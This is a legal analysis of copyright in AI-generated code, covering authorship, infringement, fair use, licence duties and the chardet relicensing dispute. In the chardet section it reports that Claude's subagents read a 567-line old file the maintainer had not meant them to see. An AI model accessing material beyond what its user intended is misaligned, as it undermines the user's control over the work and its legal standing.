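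The court had probably not ruled in Allen's case by autumn 2026. *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection*, a case tracker from the law firm McBrayer, expected a decision in the second or third quarter of the year. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) still treated the case as open on 7 July. On 31 October, *AI has no copyright?* by the copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz (2026) listed the best-known American disputes and referred to Allen's only as a "refusal".

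### From pictures to programs

One precedent in the Office's brief is about software and fits the student's case better than any case about a photograph. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a woman told a team of programmers which tasks a program should perform and how it should sort the data. She wrote none of the code and knew no programming language. The Ninth Circuit held that a person who "merely describes to an author what the commissioned work should do" is not a joint author. The student knows some Python, but her request for a cache class also just described what the code should do.

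The programmers in that case were human authors, while the student has no human rival. A supporter of Allen could press this difference, but it doesn't help the student much, because Thaler's picture had no rival author either and still ended up with no author.

More detailed prompts could change the result. The Office's brief also discusses *Andrien v. Southern Ocean County Chamber of Commerce*, in which a man assembled a set of maps and had a printing firm combine them. The appeals court concluded that he could be the author because he had directed the work in specific detail and the printers only had to transcribe it. Similarly, a student could write out a Python class in English, statement by statement, with every method name and comment, and ask a model to translate it into code. The English text would be her own work, and much of it would still be perceptible in the code. This seems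 to be the strongest claim to authorship a prompter could have, though writing such a prompt takes nearly as long as writing the class.

Coding assistants also give their users more control than Midjourney gave Allen. The U.S. Copyright Office found no sign that his first 623 prompts influenced how the system processed the 624th, and he could only accept or reject a whole image. In a footnote, it set aside newer image models that let people edit a picture step by step in plain English. A student can ask a coding assistant to split one method in two and leave the other 50 lines alone. She makes a choice about expression if she specifies where to split the method and what each half should contain, but she leaves that choice to the model if she types "make this cleaner".

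The argument from the twelve pitchers also needs care when applied to code. A model with no randomness returns the same class every time for the same prompt, but the student controls its wording no more than if the output varied. And if every model and programmer would write a method in nearly the same way, copyright would probably not protect it even if the student had typed it herself.

### The EU, Britain, Ireland and China

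Copyright in European Union law also depends on human choices. The software directive defines the author of a program as the natural person or group of people who created it, although member states may let a company hold the rights. In *Painer* (2011), which concerned a portrait photograph, the CJEU looked for free and creative choices, such as pose, lighting and framing. In *Football Dataco* (2012), which concerned football fixture lists, the court held that labour and skill cannot replace such choices. Neither case involved AI, but together they suggest that a European court would give little weight to the number of prompts Allen wrote.

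A Prague court reached that kind of result in 2023, when it refused to protect a picture from an image generator. The man who claimed it had offered little beyond his own word that he wrote the prompt. In 2024 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, surveyed them on generative AI and copyright. Most of those that replied thought AI output could qualify for copyright only if a person had made a significant creative contribution, and they saw no need for a new right in purely generated material. The replies are political opinions that do not bind courts. On this evidence, a student in Germany or France who pasted the class unchanged would be in much the same position as an American one.

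Britain has a special rule for works that a computer generates without a human author, and it applies to programs because British law counts them as literary works. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author is taken to be "the person by whom the arrangements necessary for the creation of ...". Copyright lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the computer generated the work.

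The student could argue that she made the arrangements by opening the tool and asking for a cache, while the model's developer could argue that the relevant arrangements were building and training the model. The High Court considered a similar question in *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), which concerned the images displayed while someone played a pool video game. It treated the programmer as the person who had made the arrangements, and held that the player had contributed nothing artistic. A student who asks for a particular program does more than a player taking a shot, so the case does not rule out her claim.

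It is also unclear whether generated code is original enough for copyright. British courts now use the same test as the EU, which requires a literary work to be the author's own intellectual creation. It is hard to see how a work with no human author could meet that test, so section 9(3) may protect very little. In December 2024 the British government proposed to abolish section 9(3) unless a consultation produced evidence of its value, so a student relying on it would need to check that it is still in force.

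Ireland's Copyright and Related Rights Act 2000 contains a similar rule, which protects a work for 70 years after it is first lawfully made available to the public. But Ireland is also bound by the EU software directive, which defines an author as human, so the rule is an uncertain basis for claiming copyright in generated code.

Chinese courts have been more willing to accept users as authors. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled on a picture of a young woman that a man had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. A blogger had used it without permission to illustrate a poem. The court recognised the man as the author and awarded him 500 yuan (about $70), because he had made his own intellectual choices when he picked the prompts, set the parameters and adjusted them after seeing earlier results. The US Copyright Office would treat most of those choices as ideas, which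 copyright does not protect.

Chinese courts have not protected all generated work, though. A court in Zhangjiagang later rejected a designer's claim to generated pictures of children's chairs, partly because she could not show how she had arrived at them. These rulings concern pictures and do not bind other Chinese courts. If judges applied the same reasoning to code, a student with a long record of specific revisions would have a reasonable claim, while one who pasted in the first answer to a single request would have a weak one.

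### Is "AI has no copyright" an exaggeration?

Guadamuz thinks the popular belief that AI works have no copyright is poorly supported. He points out that the famous examples are all American, and that many supposedly AI-made works contain characters that people designed by traditional methods. His main concern is software. Google reports that AI generates 75% of its new code, up from 25% in 2024, and one estimate for new code in general is around 50%. If none of that code had copyright, one of the world's most profitable industries would be moving into the public domain. He suggests that we could accept that outcome or adapt the law, but also that existing law may already have the necessary tools.

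He is right that the law varies by country, as the British and Chinese rules show. His point about mixed works also fits the US Copyright Office's reasoning. The Office says it has registered thousands of works made with AI, but that protection covers only what people contributed. Copyright can likewise cover the human contribution to a large program that includes some generated files.

The argument from consequences is weaker. Damage to the software industry might persuade Congress to change the Act, but it does not show that a person who typed a prompt is an author under current law. The percentages also count a line that a model wrote from an engineer's detailed design the same as a line from a one-sentence request, though only the first has much chance of containing the engineer's own expression. So "AI has no copyright" is an exaggeration for Google's code as a whole, but it is probably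 accurate for code that a student in the United States requested in one sentence and pasted in unchanged.

Other commentators expect more serious consequences. In *Vibe Coding Authorship*, Lee (2026) examines "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and a model writes the code. Lee, who supported Allen in court, argues that the Office's restrictive view of authorship has caused a "copyright contraction". Bloomberg Law's *Vibe Coding Adds More Cracks to Software's Thin Copyright Shield* (2026) raises the possibility of a new form of intellectual property for such code. According to Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection*, companies are already recording what their engineers contribute, keeping people involved in valuable projects and relying more on trade secrets.

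### Three versions of the cache class

A student who pastes in model-written code unchanged probably owns no copyright in it under US law. Renaming `items` to `results` doesn't change that, because copyright does not protect names. Asking for five versions and keeping the best one doesn't help much either, and Allen conceded that picking one shell on a beach may not make a person its owner.

In a second version, she moves the removal of old items into a separate class, adds a record of how often lookups succeed, and rewrites the comments to explain her design. She probably owns those changes if they contain some creative choice, but her copyright does not cover the lines the model wrote. A classmate who copies her version may therefore infringe, but is free to use the model's original answer if they can get it. If she had only fixed a bug in the one sensible way, she would not own the fix,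 even if the bug took her a long time to find.

In the third version, the 60 generated lines are one file in a 2,000-line project that the student otherwise wrote by hand. She owns the other 1,940 lines, so far as they are original, and perhaps the way she organised the whole. The comic book "Zarya of the Dawn" is a close parallel. Kristina Kashtanova wrote its text and made its pictures with Midjourney, and the US Copyright Office limited the registration to the text and the selection and arrangement of text and pictures. Somebody who copied the student's entire project would be copying her work, though probably not if they took only the generated cache file.

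If a student wanted to register her project, she would have to exclude any generated material that was more than trivial. The U.S. Copyright Office asks only for a brief statement, not a list of tools or exact proportions. Whether one generated file in a 2,000-line project is trivial is debatable, but she could exclude it in a few words. Deliberately omitting the statement could give an opponent grounds to attack the registration later.

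### An MIT or GPL notice on code that nobody owns

Open-source licences depend on copyright, as FOSS Force (2026) also points out, so the student's notice cannot bind anyone who copies only lines that nobody owns. If she releases the version with the unchanged cache under the MIT licence, a stranger in the United States who copies only the cache file can probably leave out her name and the licence text, and she could not sue for copyright infringement. If she chose the GPL instead, the stranger could put the file into a closed product without publishing any source code. Version 2 of the GPL states that nobody has to accept it, but that nothing else gives permission to modify or distribute the program. The second statement is wrong for code without copyright, because nobody needs permission to use it that way.

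The student's GPL notice still applies to everything she owns in the project. A company that distributes a modified version of the whole project is also using her hand-written code, so it must follow the GPL for the combined program. The company could take out the generated file and use it without following the licence, but it would first have to identify that file.

The notice is also useful because copyright depends on the country. A recipient in Britain might be copying code that section 9(3) assigns to the student, and the MIT licence gives permission to do so. The licence also includes a warranty disclaimer, which is worth giving people whether or not the student owns the code.

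Her notice does not create ownership, and it can mislead people about who wrote the code. US law makes it an offence to put a copyright notice on something with fraudulent intent while knowing that the notice is false. A student who adds the standard licence file in good faith is nowhere near that. She could still be more accurate by adding a sentence to the project's description:

```text
A language model generated cache.py. If I have any rights in
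that file, I license them under the MIT licence too.
```

This gives permission where she turns out to be the owner and makes no claim where she does not. (It assumes that the file copies nobody else's code.)

### The Claude Code leak

In March 2026 the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked online, and takedown notices against copies followed. Before the leak, Anthropic had advertised how little of its code people still wrote. A post about Lee's paper quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as saying "There's no more manually written code anywhere at the company". If prompts alone do not make someone an author, anyone who received a notice could question how much of the code Anthropic owned.

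Neither a copyright takedown notice nor the removal of code establishes who owns it. Under US law, the sender must state under penalty of perjury that it is authorised to act for the copyright owner. The website usually removes the material promptly, without investigating who wrote each file, because prompt removal protects it from liability. The person who posted the copy can object, and the website may then restore it unless the sender goes to court. A judge would examine authorship only if somebody fought the case.

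Anthropic would have had reasonable arguments in such a case. Cherny was describing how the company worked at the time, and engineers may still have written older files, edited generated ones or arranged the parts in a creative way. Anyone who posted the entire program would have copied those contributions too. The company would have a weaker claim against someone who took a single file that a model had written from a short request.

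An outsider would struggle to identify such a file, since leaked source code does not normally show who or what wrote each line. Anthropic's internal records might show this, and the other side in a lawsuit could ask to see them. Similarly, the student's chat history and saved versions are the best evidence of what she wrote, but they would also show a court which 60 lines she did not write.

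## When generated code infringes someone else's copyright

If the 60 lines reproduce protected code from an existing program, the copyright owner can sue the student for infringement, even though a model wrote the lines and she does not own them. Under US law, the owner must prove a valid copyright, copying in fact, and substantial similarity, meaning that the new code takes enough protected expression from the old.

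A valid copyright is usually the easy part of an infringement claim to prove. A registration made within five years of publication counts as evidence of validity, which the student would have to rebut. But if a model also generated the older library from short prompts, the library's owner probably has no US copyright in that code.

Copying in fact means that the new code came from the old code, directly or through other copies. Someone rarely witnesses the copying, so copyright owners usually show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two texts share details unlikely to occur by chance. They may also have to rule out a common source.

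*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Judge Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), an appeal about AI training, describes how the trial judge checked for copying. Ross, a start-up, built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database. A contractor wrote training questions for Ross and drew on Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of the points of law in a court opinion. A question and a headnote could have looked alike just because both followed the opinion, so the judge compared all three texts. He started with 2,830 headnotes that Ross's own expert had found to be close to the questions. For 2,243 of them, the question was so similar to the headnote and so different from the opinion that he thought no reasonable juror could doubt the copying.

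The same comparison would work for code. A resemblance between a student's program and somebody's library proves little if both follow a textbook example, but much more if both depart from it in the same way.

### Removing what nobody owns

Anyone may copy the unprotected parts of a program, so a court has to set those aside before deciding whether two programs are too similar. The usual American method comes from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), decided by the federal appeals court in New York. A programmer who moved from Computer Associates to Altai took source code with him, and about 30% of a component he wrote for Altai was copied from it. Altai's management learned of this when Computer Associates sued, and then had eight other programmers rewrite the component without access to the copied code. Altai paid $364,444 for the infringement in the first version, but the court found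 that the rewritten version did not infringe.

The method has three steps. During abstraction, the court describes the older program at several levels, from single lines through functions and modules up to its overall purpose. During filtration, it removes the unprotected material at each level. During comparison, it considers how much of the remaining material was copied into the newer program and how important that part was to the older program as a whole. Other federal appeals courts phrase their tests differently, but several have adopted filtration in some form.

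Much of the filtering depends on the merger doctrine. If an idea has only one or a few sensible expressions, protecting the expression would give its author control of the idea, so copyright protects neither. Courts also filter out public domain material and anything dictated by outside circumstances, such as the hardware, the need to work with another program, or widely accepted programming practice.

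In *Oracle v. Google* (2014), the Federal Circuit, another appeals court, held that merger depends on the choices open to the first programmer. Someone who copies a popular interface therefore can't rely on merger by arguing that they had only one option if the original author had dozens.

Copying can also be too trivial to infringe, but this defence is narrower than programmers tend to assume. In the same case, Google had copied a nine-line function called `rangeCheck`, which checks that a range fits inside a list. The trial judge, a hobby programmer, said he had written blocks of code like it a hundred times. The jury still found infringement, and the Federal Circuit upheld that finding, though the two companies agreed on zero damages for the copying.

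### A textbook sort and a knitting parser

Suppose the student asks for an insertion sort and gets this:

```python
def insertion_sort(items):
    for i in range(1, len(items)):
        current = items[i]
        j = i - 1
        while j >= 0 and items[j] > current:
            items[j + 1] = items[j]
            j -= 1
        items[j + 1] = current
    return items
```

Thousands of repositories contain nearly the same insertion sort as the generated code, and the owner of any one of them would lose an infringement claim. Copyright does not protect the algorithm, because it is an idea. Under the merger doctrine, it also does not protect most of the statements, because the algorithm requires the outer loop to start at the second item and the inner loop to move backwards. The counter names `i` and `j` are conventional, so they are unprotected too. Once a court filters out these elements,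 it has nothing left to compare. The owner would also have trouble proving that the lines came from that repository rather than another.

Now suppose another student asks for a parser that reads knitting patterns, in which `k2 p2` means two knit stitches followed by two purl stitches. The model returns 60 lines, including these:

```python
# A purl is only a knit seen from behind, so store both as knits.
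def read_stitch(word, facing):
    kind, count = word[0], int(word[1:] or 1)
    flipped = (kind == "p") != (facing == "back")
    return Stitch(count, flipped)
```

Somebody's published library contains the same function and the same comment. A court might sort the library's version like this (the line counts are invented, and two expert witnesses would probably disagree about some of them):

| Part of the parser | Lines | After filtration |
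|---|---|---|
| Imports and file opening | 8 | Removed as standard practice |
| Rules that the pattern notation fixes | 14 | Removed, because any compatible parser needs them |
| Splitting rows into words | 9 | Removed as a common technique |
| Helper functions and comments for flipped stitches | 21 | Mostly stays |
| Error messages full of knitting jokes | 8 | Stays |

Anyone may store purls as flipped knits, because copyright doesn't protect an idea about how to represent data. It can protect the particular set of helper functions, their arrangement and the comments. If 25 of the last 29 lines reappear in the student's file, including the jokes, the copyright owner has a strong case, and renaming `facing` to `side` would barely weaken it.

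### "I never saw the original"

Students who had never heard of the library may still be liable to its owner, because infringement requires no intent. Altai had to pay even though its management did not know about the copying. In 1976 a New York court held that George Harrison had infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine" when he unknowingly copied it in his song "My Sweet Lord".

A person can also copy a work without having seen it or knowing that it exists, for example by photocopying a book that plagiarises it. The library's owner could argue that the student did the same with the parser, because the provider copied the library into its training data, the model reproduced part of the library, and the student pasted in the result.

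American courts have not settled whether a model's training on copyrighted code counts as access by the student who uses the model. The argument in favour is that she used a tool whose maker had copied the code, much as an employer uses a programmer who has read it. The argument against is that access has always meant the defendant's own opportunity to encounter the work, and that a student has no control over a training set she can't inspect. The copyright owner may also be able to show access without relying on the training. If the code was in a public software library, the student could have found it herself, although availability somewhere on the internet is weak evidence of access. Striking similarity can make up for that weakness.

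Independent creation is a complete defence. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1936 that if someone who had never known Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" somehow composed it, they would be an author and would not infringe. The defence works if nobody copied the code from the library at any stage, so the student would argue that the model wrote the parser from general patterns.

For simple code this is quite plausible. The model that Meeus and colleagues tested could write some functions almost verbatim even before it trained on the files containing them, though copies elsewhere in its earlier training data could explain some of those. It is much less plausible for a parser that contains the same jokes. The owner would want to show that the library was in the training data, which is possible with open datasets but would require the provider's cooperation or a court order for most commercial models.

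### Training a model and pasting its answer

A provider copies files to build a training set, and its finished model may retain some passages. A student who copies the model's answer into her project, and perhaps publishes it, is acting separately and needs her own defence. Even if a court held that training on public code was fair use, she would still have to defend the copy in her repository. A ruling that training infringed would also not make every answer an infringing copy.

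The ruling against Ross concerns AI training. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld the judgment for Thomson Reuters. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) calls it the first ruling of its kind by a US appeals court. Judge Montgomery-Reeves described the dispute as an ordinary copyright case. The headnotes were creative enough for protection, and Ross had used them for a very similar purpose to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross did not contest on appeal that its contractor had copied them.

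Ross's product answered questions with passages from court opinions, which have no copyright. It never gave users a headnote or generated text of its own, so the case offers almost no guidance on liability for output. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed this was not a generative AI case, but that copyright lawyers expect other parties to test its reasoning in such cases soon. In June 2025, two federal trial judges in California accepted the training of language models on books as fair use. The authors who sued had not shown in either case that the model gave users substantial copies of their books.

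The *Ross* case may not be over. Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that the company has asked all the judges of the Third Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the panel "asked the wrong question" at each step. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court got merger wrong and did fair use a disservice. Merger is the issue most relevant to programmers. A headnote states a point of law briefly, often in wording close to the court's own, and a short function states an algorithm under similar constraints. If judges find creativity in headnotes, owners of short functions will cite those rulings.

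GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT could repeat. The Munich Regional Court ruled on the case, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, on 11 November 2025. As Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, the court found that both the memorised text inside the model and the text it produced in response to a prompt were reproductions.

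OpenAI relied on Germany's exception for text and data mining, which allows copying for automated text analysis. The judges accepted that the exception could cover the preparation of training data. It did not cover memorised lyrics because keeping them in the model served no further analysis, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, by the international law firm CMS, summarises the result as a ban on storing protected content in a model and reproducing it in output.

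The Munich court's reasoning depends on proof that a model has memorised a particular text, so it does not make every model an unlawful copy of everything in its training data. A week earlier, the English High Court had held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that an image model was not itself an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures it had trained on. The two courts considered different facts and applied different laws, but they also seem to disagree about what it means to store a work. For code, the Munich approach would apply to the Quake routine that Copilot once repeated with its comments, but not to the insertion sort.

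OpenAI had also argued that users alone were responsible for the output. CMS reports that the court disagreed and held OpenAI responsible as the developer and provider of the models. Thyagarajan, in *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*, adds that simple prompts did not shift liability to the user. "A parser for knitting patterns" is a very simple prompt, so a German student who used it could cite the judgment if the copyright owner blamed her for the model's answer.

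It would help her less once she published the code, because publishing it is her own act. Härting's *GEMA wins against OpenAI strengthening copyright in the age of AI*, a law firm's commentary, warns companies that owners can also seek injunctions and damages from businesses that use AI systems. The judgment is not final either, as Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court.

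There is no well-known judgment in any country against a student, or anyone else, who merely pasted a model's code into a project. The prominent plaintiffs have sued companies, as the programmers in *Doe v. GitHub* did over Copilot. Companies are the sensible targets because they have the money and the training data. The lack of judgments does not mean that users are immune, since small disputes tend to end before reaching court, when the user receives a letter and deletes the code.

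### Seen by one examiner, or by everyone

American fair use depends on four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took, and the effect on the work's market. The statute lists teaching as an example of a fair use purpose. A student who hands in the parser for a grade makes no money from it, and code is more functional than most protected works. The library's owner loses no customers when one examiner reads the file. But the student took the most creative part and used it for its original purpose, which weighs against her. Fair use would probably still protect the copy that only the examiner sees, although no court has ruled on this exact situation.

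European law relies on a fixed list of exceptions. The software directive has none for coursework, but the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires member states to allow digital uses that illustrate teaching, including uses of computer programs. The use must be non-commercial and take place under a school's or university's responsibility, on its premises or in a secure online environment for students and staff. The 2019 directive's recitals mention examinations. The student must also name the source and author unless this is impossible. She has a fair argument that it was impossible if she could not have discovered where the model's code came from. National versions vary, and a member state may withdraw the exception for uses that suitable licences already cover.

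British law is more explicit. Section 32 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 allows fair dealing with a work for the sole purpose of illustration for instruction, and counts answering examination questions as part of instruction. The use must be non-commercial and include an acknowledgement unless that is impractical. Coursework for credit seems close enough to an examination for a student to rely on this, at least for a modest amount of copied code. A court would still ask whether the dealing was fair, and taking the best part of someone's library would count against the student.

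Once she posts the project publicly, the European exception no longer applies, because a public repository is not a secure environment for a class. Section 32 probably fails as well, since a portfolio for employers is not solely an illustration for instruction. In the United States she can still argue fair use, which even a company can win with, as Google did at the Supreme Court in *Google v. Oracle* (2021). Google had copied about 11,500 lines of declarations, the part of Java's interface that programmers already knew, to build a new platform for phones. The student's case is much weaker because she offers the parser for the same job as the original, and her MIT licence allows companies to use it too.

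### What an owner can realistically get

An owner who finds the parser on GitHub will most likely send a takedown notice. If the notice concerns only part of a repository, GitHub generally gives the user about one business day to make changes and may disable the repository if they don't. Deleting the file in a new commit isn't enough, because the old version stays in the project's history until she rewrites that history. Replacing the code with her own normally ends the matter. In Germany the first step is often a lawyer's warning letter. The owner can claim the costs of the letter, but the law limits them for a first letter to a private individual.

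Damages are less likely than the figures in American law suggest. A court can award statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 per work without proof of loss. These can rise to $150,000 for wilful infringement and fall to $200 if the infringer had no reason to know they were infringing. The owner can claim statutory damages only if they registered the work before the infringement began or within three months of publication, and many open-source authors never register anything. Otherwise, the owner must prove a loss or claim the student's profits. Coursework earns no profits, and a loss is hard to prove when the library is free, though an author who also sells commercial licences could point to the usual fee.

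The owner can also bring a cheaper claim before the Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal in the US Copyright Office, which can award up to $7,500 per work even if the owner registered late. The student may refuse to take part, and the owner must then go to an ordinary court or give up. In Britain, a defendant who did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the work was in copyright owes no damages, but a court can still order her to stop using it.

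### The chardet rewrite

The most detailed public argument about AI and derivative works concerns chardet, a Python library that guesses the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 as a port of Mozilla's code, under the LGPL. The LGPL is less restrictive than the GPL: it keeps modified versions of a library under the same licence but lets programs under other licences use the library. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained chardet since 2012, rewrote it with Anthropic's Claude and released the result as version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence on 2 March 2026. Two days later, Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to relicense the project.

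Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, quotes both men. Pilgrim wrote that the claim of a complete rewrite was "irrelevant" because the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the original code. In a clean-room project, one team describes what a program does and a second team, which has never seen its code, writes a new one. Pilgrim argued that the maintainers had not worked this way and that adding a code generator gave them no extra rights. Blanchard agreed that it had not been a true clean room, but replied that a clean room is only a way to ensure that the new code does not derive from the old, and that he could show this by comparing the two.

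Pilgrim and Blanchard were largely arguing about different steps of the legal test. Exposure to the old code is evidence of copying in fact, and Blanchard could hardly claim independent creation after working with it for more than a decade. But a copyright owner also has to show that the new version contains protected expression from the old one, and Pilgrim's objection did not identify any.

Claude read some of the old code during the rewrite, although Blanchard had first told Pilgrim that he started in an empty repository "with no access to the old source tree". Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation*, noticed that Claude had consulted an old file listing character sets. In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard later published the full transcripts and a log of every time Claude had read old code. He had pointed Claude to some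 of those files himself, saying that he had written them. Claude's subagents (helper processes that it starts on its own) also read a 567-line file that he had not meant them to see. Claude had already written the detection engine by then, and according to the version history, 510 of those lines were Blanchard's.

Claude had also learned about chardet in training. When Blanchard asked it to describe the old design from memory, it explained the main components in detail but got some wrong and invented names for others. That looks more like knowledge of the architecture than a stored copy of the source, though asking for a description is a poor way to test whether a model could reproduce individual functions.

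Blanchard compared the versions using JPlag, the plagiarism detector that Colombo and colleagues used in their tests of ChatGPT. The average similarity between versions 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 was 0.04%, and the maximum was 1.30%. Most earlier pairs of consecutive versions had scored above 80%. JPlag found three matches totalling 47 tokens: a block of import statements, the set-up of a command-line tool, and a chance resemblance between two lists. Blanchard also reports that the version history attributes no line of 7.0.0 to Pilgrim, but this is weak evidence because the history attributes a rewritten line to whoever rewrote it.

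Corbet points out that such tools can miss derivatives. If a model translated chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, the measured similarity would be low, yet most people would call the result a derivative. A model can likewise restyle code within one language. *Altai* matters here because a court following it would also compare the programs' structure.

Blanchard has an answer at that level too. The old library ran dozens of detectors side by side, each keeping its own running score as it read the text. The new one passes the text through 12 stages that gradually rule out encodings. He argues that the techniques they still share are standard, because Google's detector and a newer one for Firefox also use them. He attributes the few remaining overlaps, such as a table of equivalent encodings and a way of counting zero bytes, to the Unicode standard and the nature of the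 task. He has an interest in this conclusion, but the code and transcripts are public, so his opponents can check it.

Richard Fontana, a co-author of the current GPL and LGPL, said he saw no basis for requiring the new version to use the LGPL, because as far as he knew nobody had identified protected expression from the old versions in it. Meeker, a lawyer, writes in *The Chardet Controversy* that this is probably right on copyright. Willison leans towards accepting the rewrite but finds the arguments on both sides credible. The Build's *You never actually own a project, you merely look after it* sides with Pilgrim. Bradley Kuhn announced that the Software Freedom Conservancy, which defends copyleft licences, was preparing a long analysis, and advised commercial users to call their lawyers in the meantime. On the evidence so far, Blanchard has the stronger copyright argument under US law,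 but no court has ruled on it.

Some of the anger was about the name. Blanchard kept "chardet" so that its users, who download it more than 130 million times a month, would get the faster version automatically. Corbet and Meeker both think this choice caused much of the trouble. Keeping the name does not make the code a derivative work, but it is awkward to release a program as the next version of chardet while calling it independent of chardet. Blanchard later moved to 0BSD, a licence that does not require a notice, partly to avoid the question of whether anyone owns Claude's code. chardet's changelog now lists 0BSD as the licence for 7.0.0.

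Other projects have had to respond. A packager said on a Fedora mailing list that the Linux distribution could stay on version 6.0.0 for quite a while but would probably face more cases like this. In November 2026, Asahi Linux, which brings Linux to Apple computers, announced a move from the MIT licence to the GPL after finding what Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) calls "LLM-assisted license laundering".

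A student who pastes a GPL-licensed parser into a chat and asks for a version that a plagiarism checker won't detect is in a worse position than Blanchard, who began with a list of requirements and a new design. She gives the model the protected file itself, so the output may well keep the file's structure, function by function, under different names. Her prompt would also be good evidence that she copied deliberately.

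## What licences require when generated code matches existing code

If 50 lines of the student's cache class are protected code from somebody's library, she can still use them lawfully by following the library's licence, even though she never visited the library's page. Open-source licences give permission to anyone who has a copy, and the common ones make no exception for copies that came from a model. But code from a model comes with no record of its source, so she may not know which licence to follow.

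A student whose generated code matches existing code needs that code's licence only if copyright law would otherwise forbid her use of it. Version 3 of the GPL includes this limit in its definition of modifying a program, which is "to copy from or adapt all or part of the work" in a way that requires copyright permission.

### What five licences require

The MIT licence has one condition, which is that the copyright notice and the licence text "shall be included in all copies or substantial portions of the Software". It does not define "substantial portions". Ten lines from a 5,000-line library may be too few, but 50 lines that form the core of a small library probably qualify.

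Apache 2.0 requires anyone who distributes the code to give recipients a copy of the licence, put "prominent notices" of their changes in the files they modified, and keep the relevant copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices. If the original project has a NOTICE file, they must also pass on the attributions in it that concern the code they took.

Anyone who distributes a program containing GPL code must keep the notices, include the licence, and state that they changed the program and when. They must also "license the entire work, as a whole, under this License" to everyone who gets a copy. If they distribute the program in compiled form, they must also provide the source code. The AGPL has nearly the same text, but also requires anyone who modifies the program to offer its source to "all users interacting with it remotely through a computer network".

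Stack Overflow users license their posts under Creative Commons BY-SA, with version 4.0 applying to posts since May 2018. Anyone who shares code from these posts must credit the author, link to the licence, say whether they changed the code, and put any adaptation under the same licence or a compatible one. GPLv3 is compatible in one direction only, so a programmer may adapt BY-SA 4.0 code for a GPLv3 project but not the reverse. Creative Commons advises against using its licences for software.

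If the match is with an MIT-licensed library, the student can comply in a few lines (the library here is invented):

```python
# get() and put() come from shelfcache, MIT licence.
# Copyright (c) 2018 Example Author
# Full licence text: LICENSES/shelfcache.txt
```

For a GPL library, a comment like this would not be enough on its own.

### When the duties begin

GPLv3 lets people make and run copies "without conditions" if they don't pass them on. Most of its duties begin when someone "conveys" the program, which means copying or sharing it in a way that "enables other parties to make or receive copies". Letting people use a program over a network without sending them a copy is not conveying, so a student can run a web service containing GPL code and keep her source private.

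The AGPL closes this gap for modified versions. Modifying includes copying part of one program into another, so a web application with AGPL code pasted into it is a modified version and must offer its users the source.

The BY-SA duties begin when someone provides the material "to the public". The MIT licence doesn't specify when its condition begins to apply, so read literally, the condition covers even a private copy on a laptop. In practice, programmers treat it as applying once someone else receives a copy.

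In the table below, "settled" means the licence text gives a clear answer that lawyers rarely dispute, and "argued" means two readings are plausible. The table covers cases where copyright protects the matching code and no exception, such as fair use, applies to public posting.

| Licence | Running the code privately | Submitting it to an examiner | Sharing it with teammates | Posting it publicly | Hosting it as a web service |
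|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Probably nothing (argued) | Notice and licence text (argued) | Notice and licence text (argued) | Notice and licence text (settled) | Probably nothing (argued) |
| Apache 2.0 | Nothing (settled) | Notices and licence text (argued) | Notices and licence text (argued) | Notices, licence text and marked changes (settled) | Nothing (settled) |
| GPLv3 | Nothing (settled) | Whole project under the GPL (argued) | Whole project under the GPL (argued) | Whole project under the GPL (settled) | Nothing (settled) |
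| AGPLv3 | Nothing (settled) | Whole project under the AGPL (argued) | Whole project under the AGPL (argued) | Whole project under the AGPL (settled) | Offer of source to users, if modified (settled) |
| CC BY-SA 4.0 | Nothing (settled) | Probably nothing (argued) | Probably nothing (argued) | Credit, link and same licence for adaptations (settled) | Probably nothing (argued) |

The last column covers code that stays on the server. A web page's JavaScript runs in the visitor's browser, so the site sends each visitor a copy and the duties for public posting apply.

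### Is submitting an assignment distribution?

There is no well-known judgment on whether a student distributes code by handing it to an examiner. Under GPLv3, a student in the United States probably does not "convey" the code this way, even though the examiner receives a copy. Conveying is a form of what the licence calls propagation, which covers only acts that would infringe copyright without permission, and fair use probably protects a copy that only the examiner sees. The British and European teaching exceptions would lead to the same result where they apply. GPLv2 uses the word "distribute" instead, and American law reserves for the copyright owner only distribution to the public, which hardly describes giving a copy to one examiner.

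The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, says in its FAQ that an organisation making copies for its own use is not distributing them, but that giving copies to contractors for use off-site is distribution. A student is not normally her university's employee, and she sends the files from her own laptop. Her submission therefore looks more like the contractor case, although the copies go to the organisation instead of from it. This favours treating submission as distribution when no copyright exception applies.

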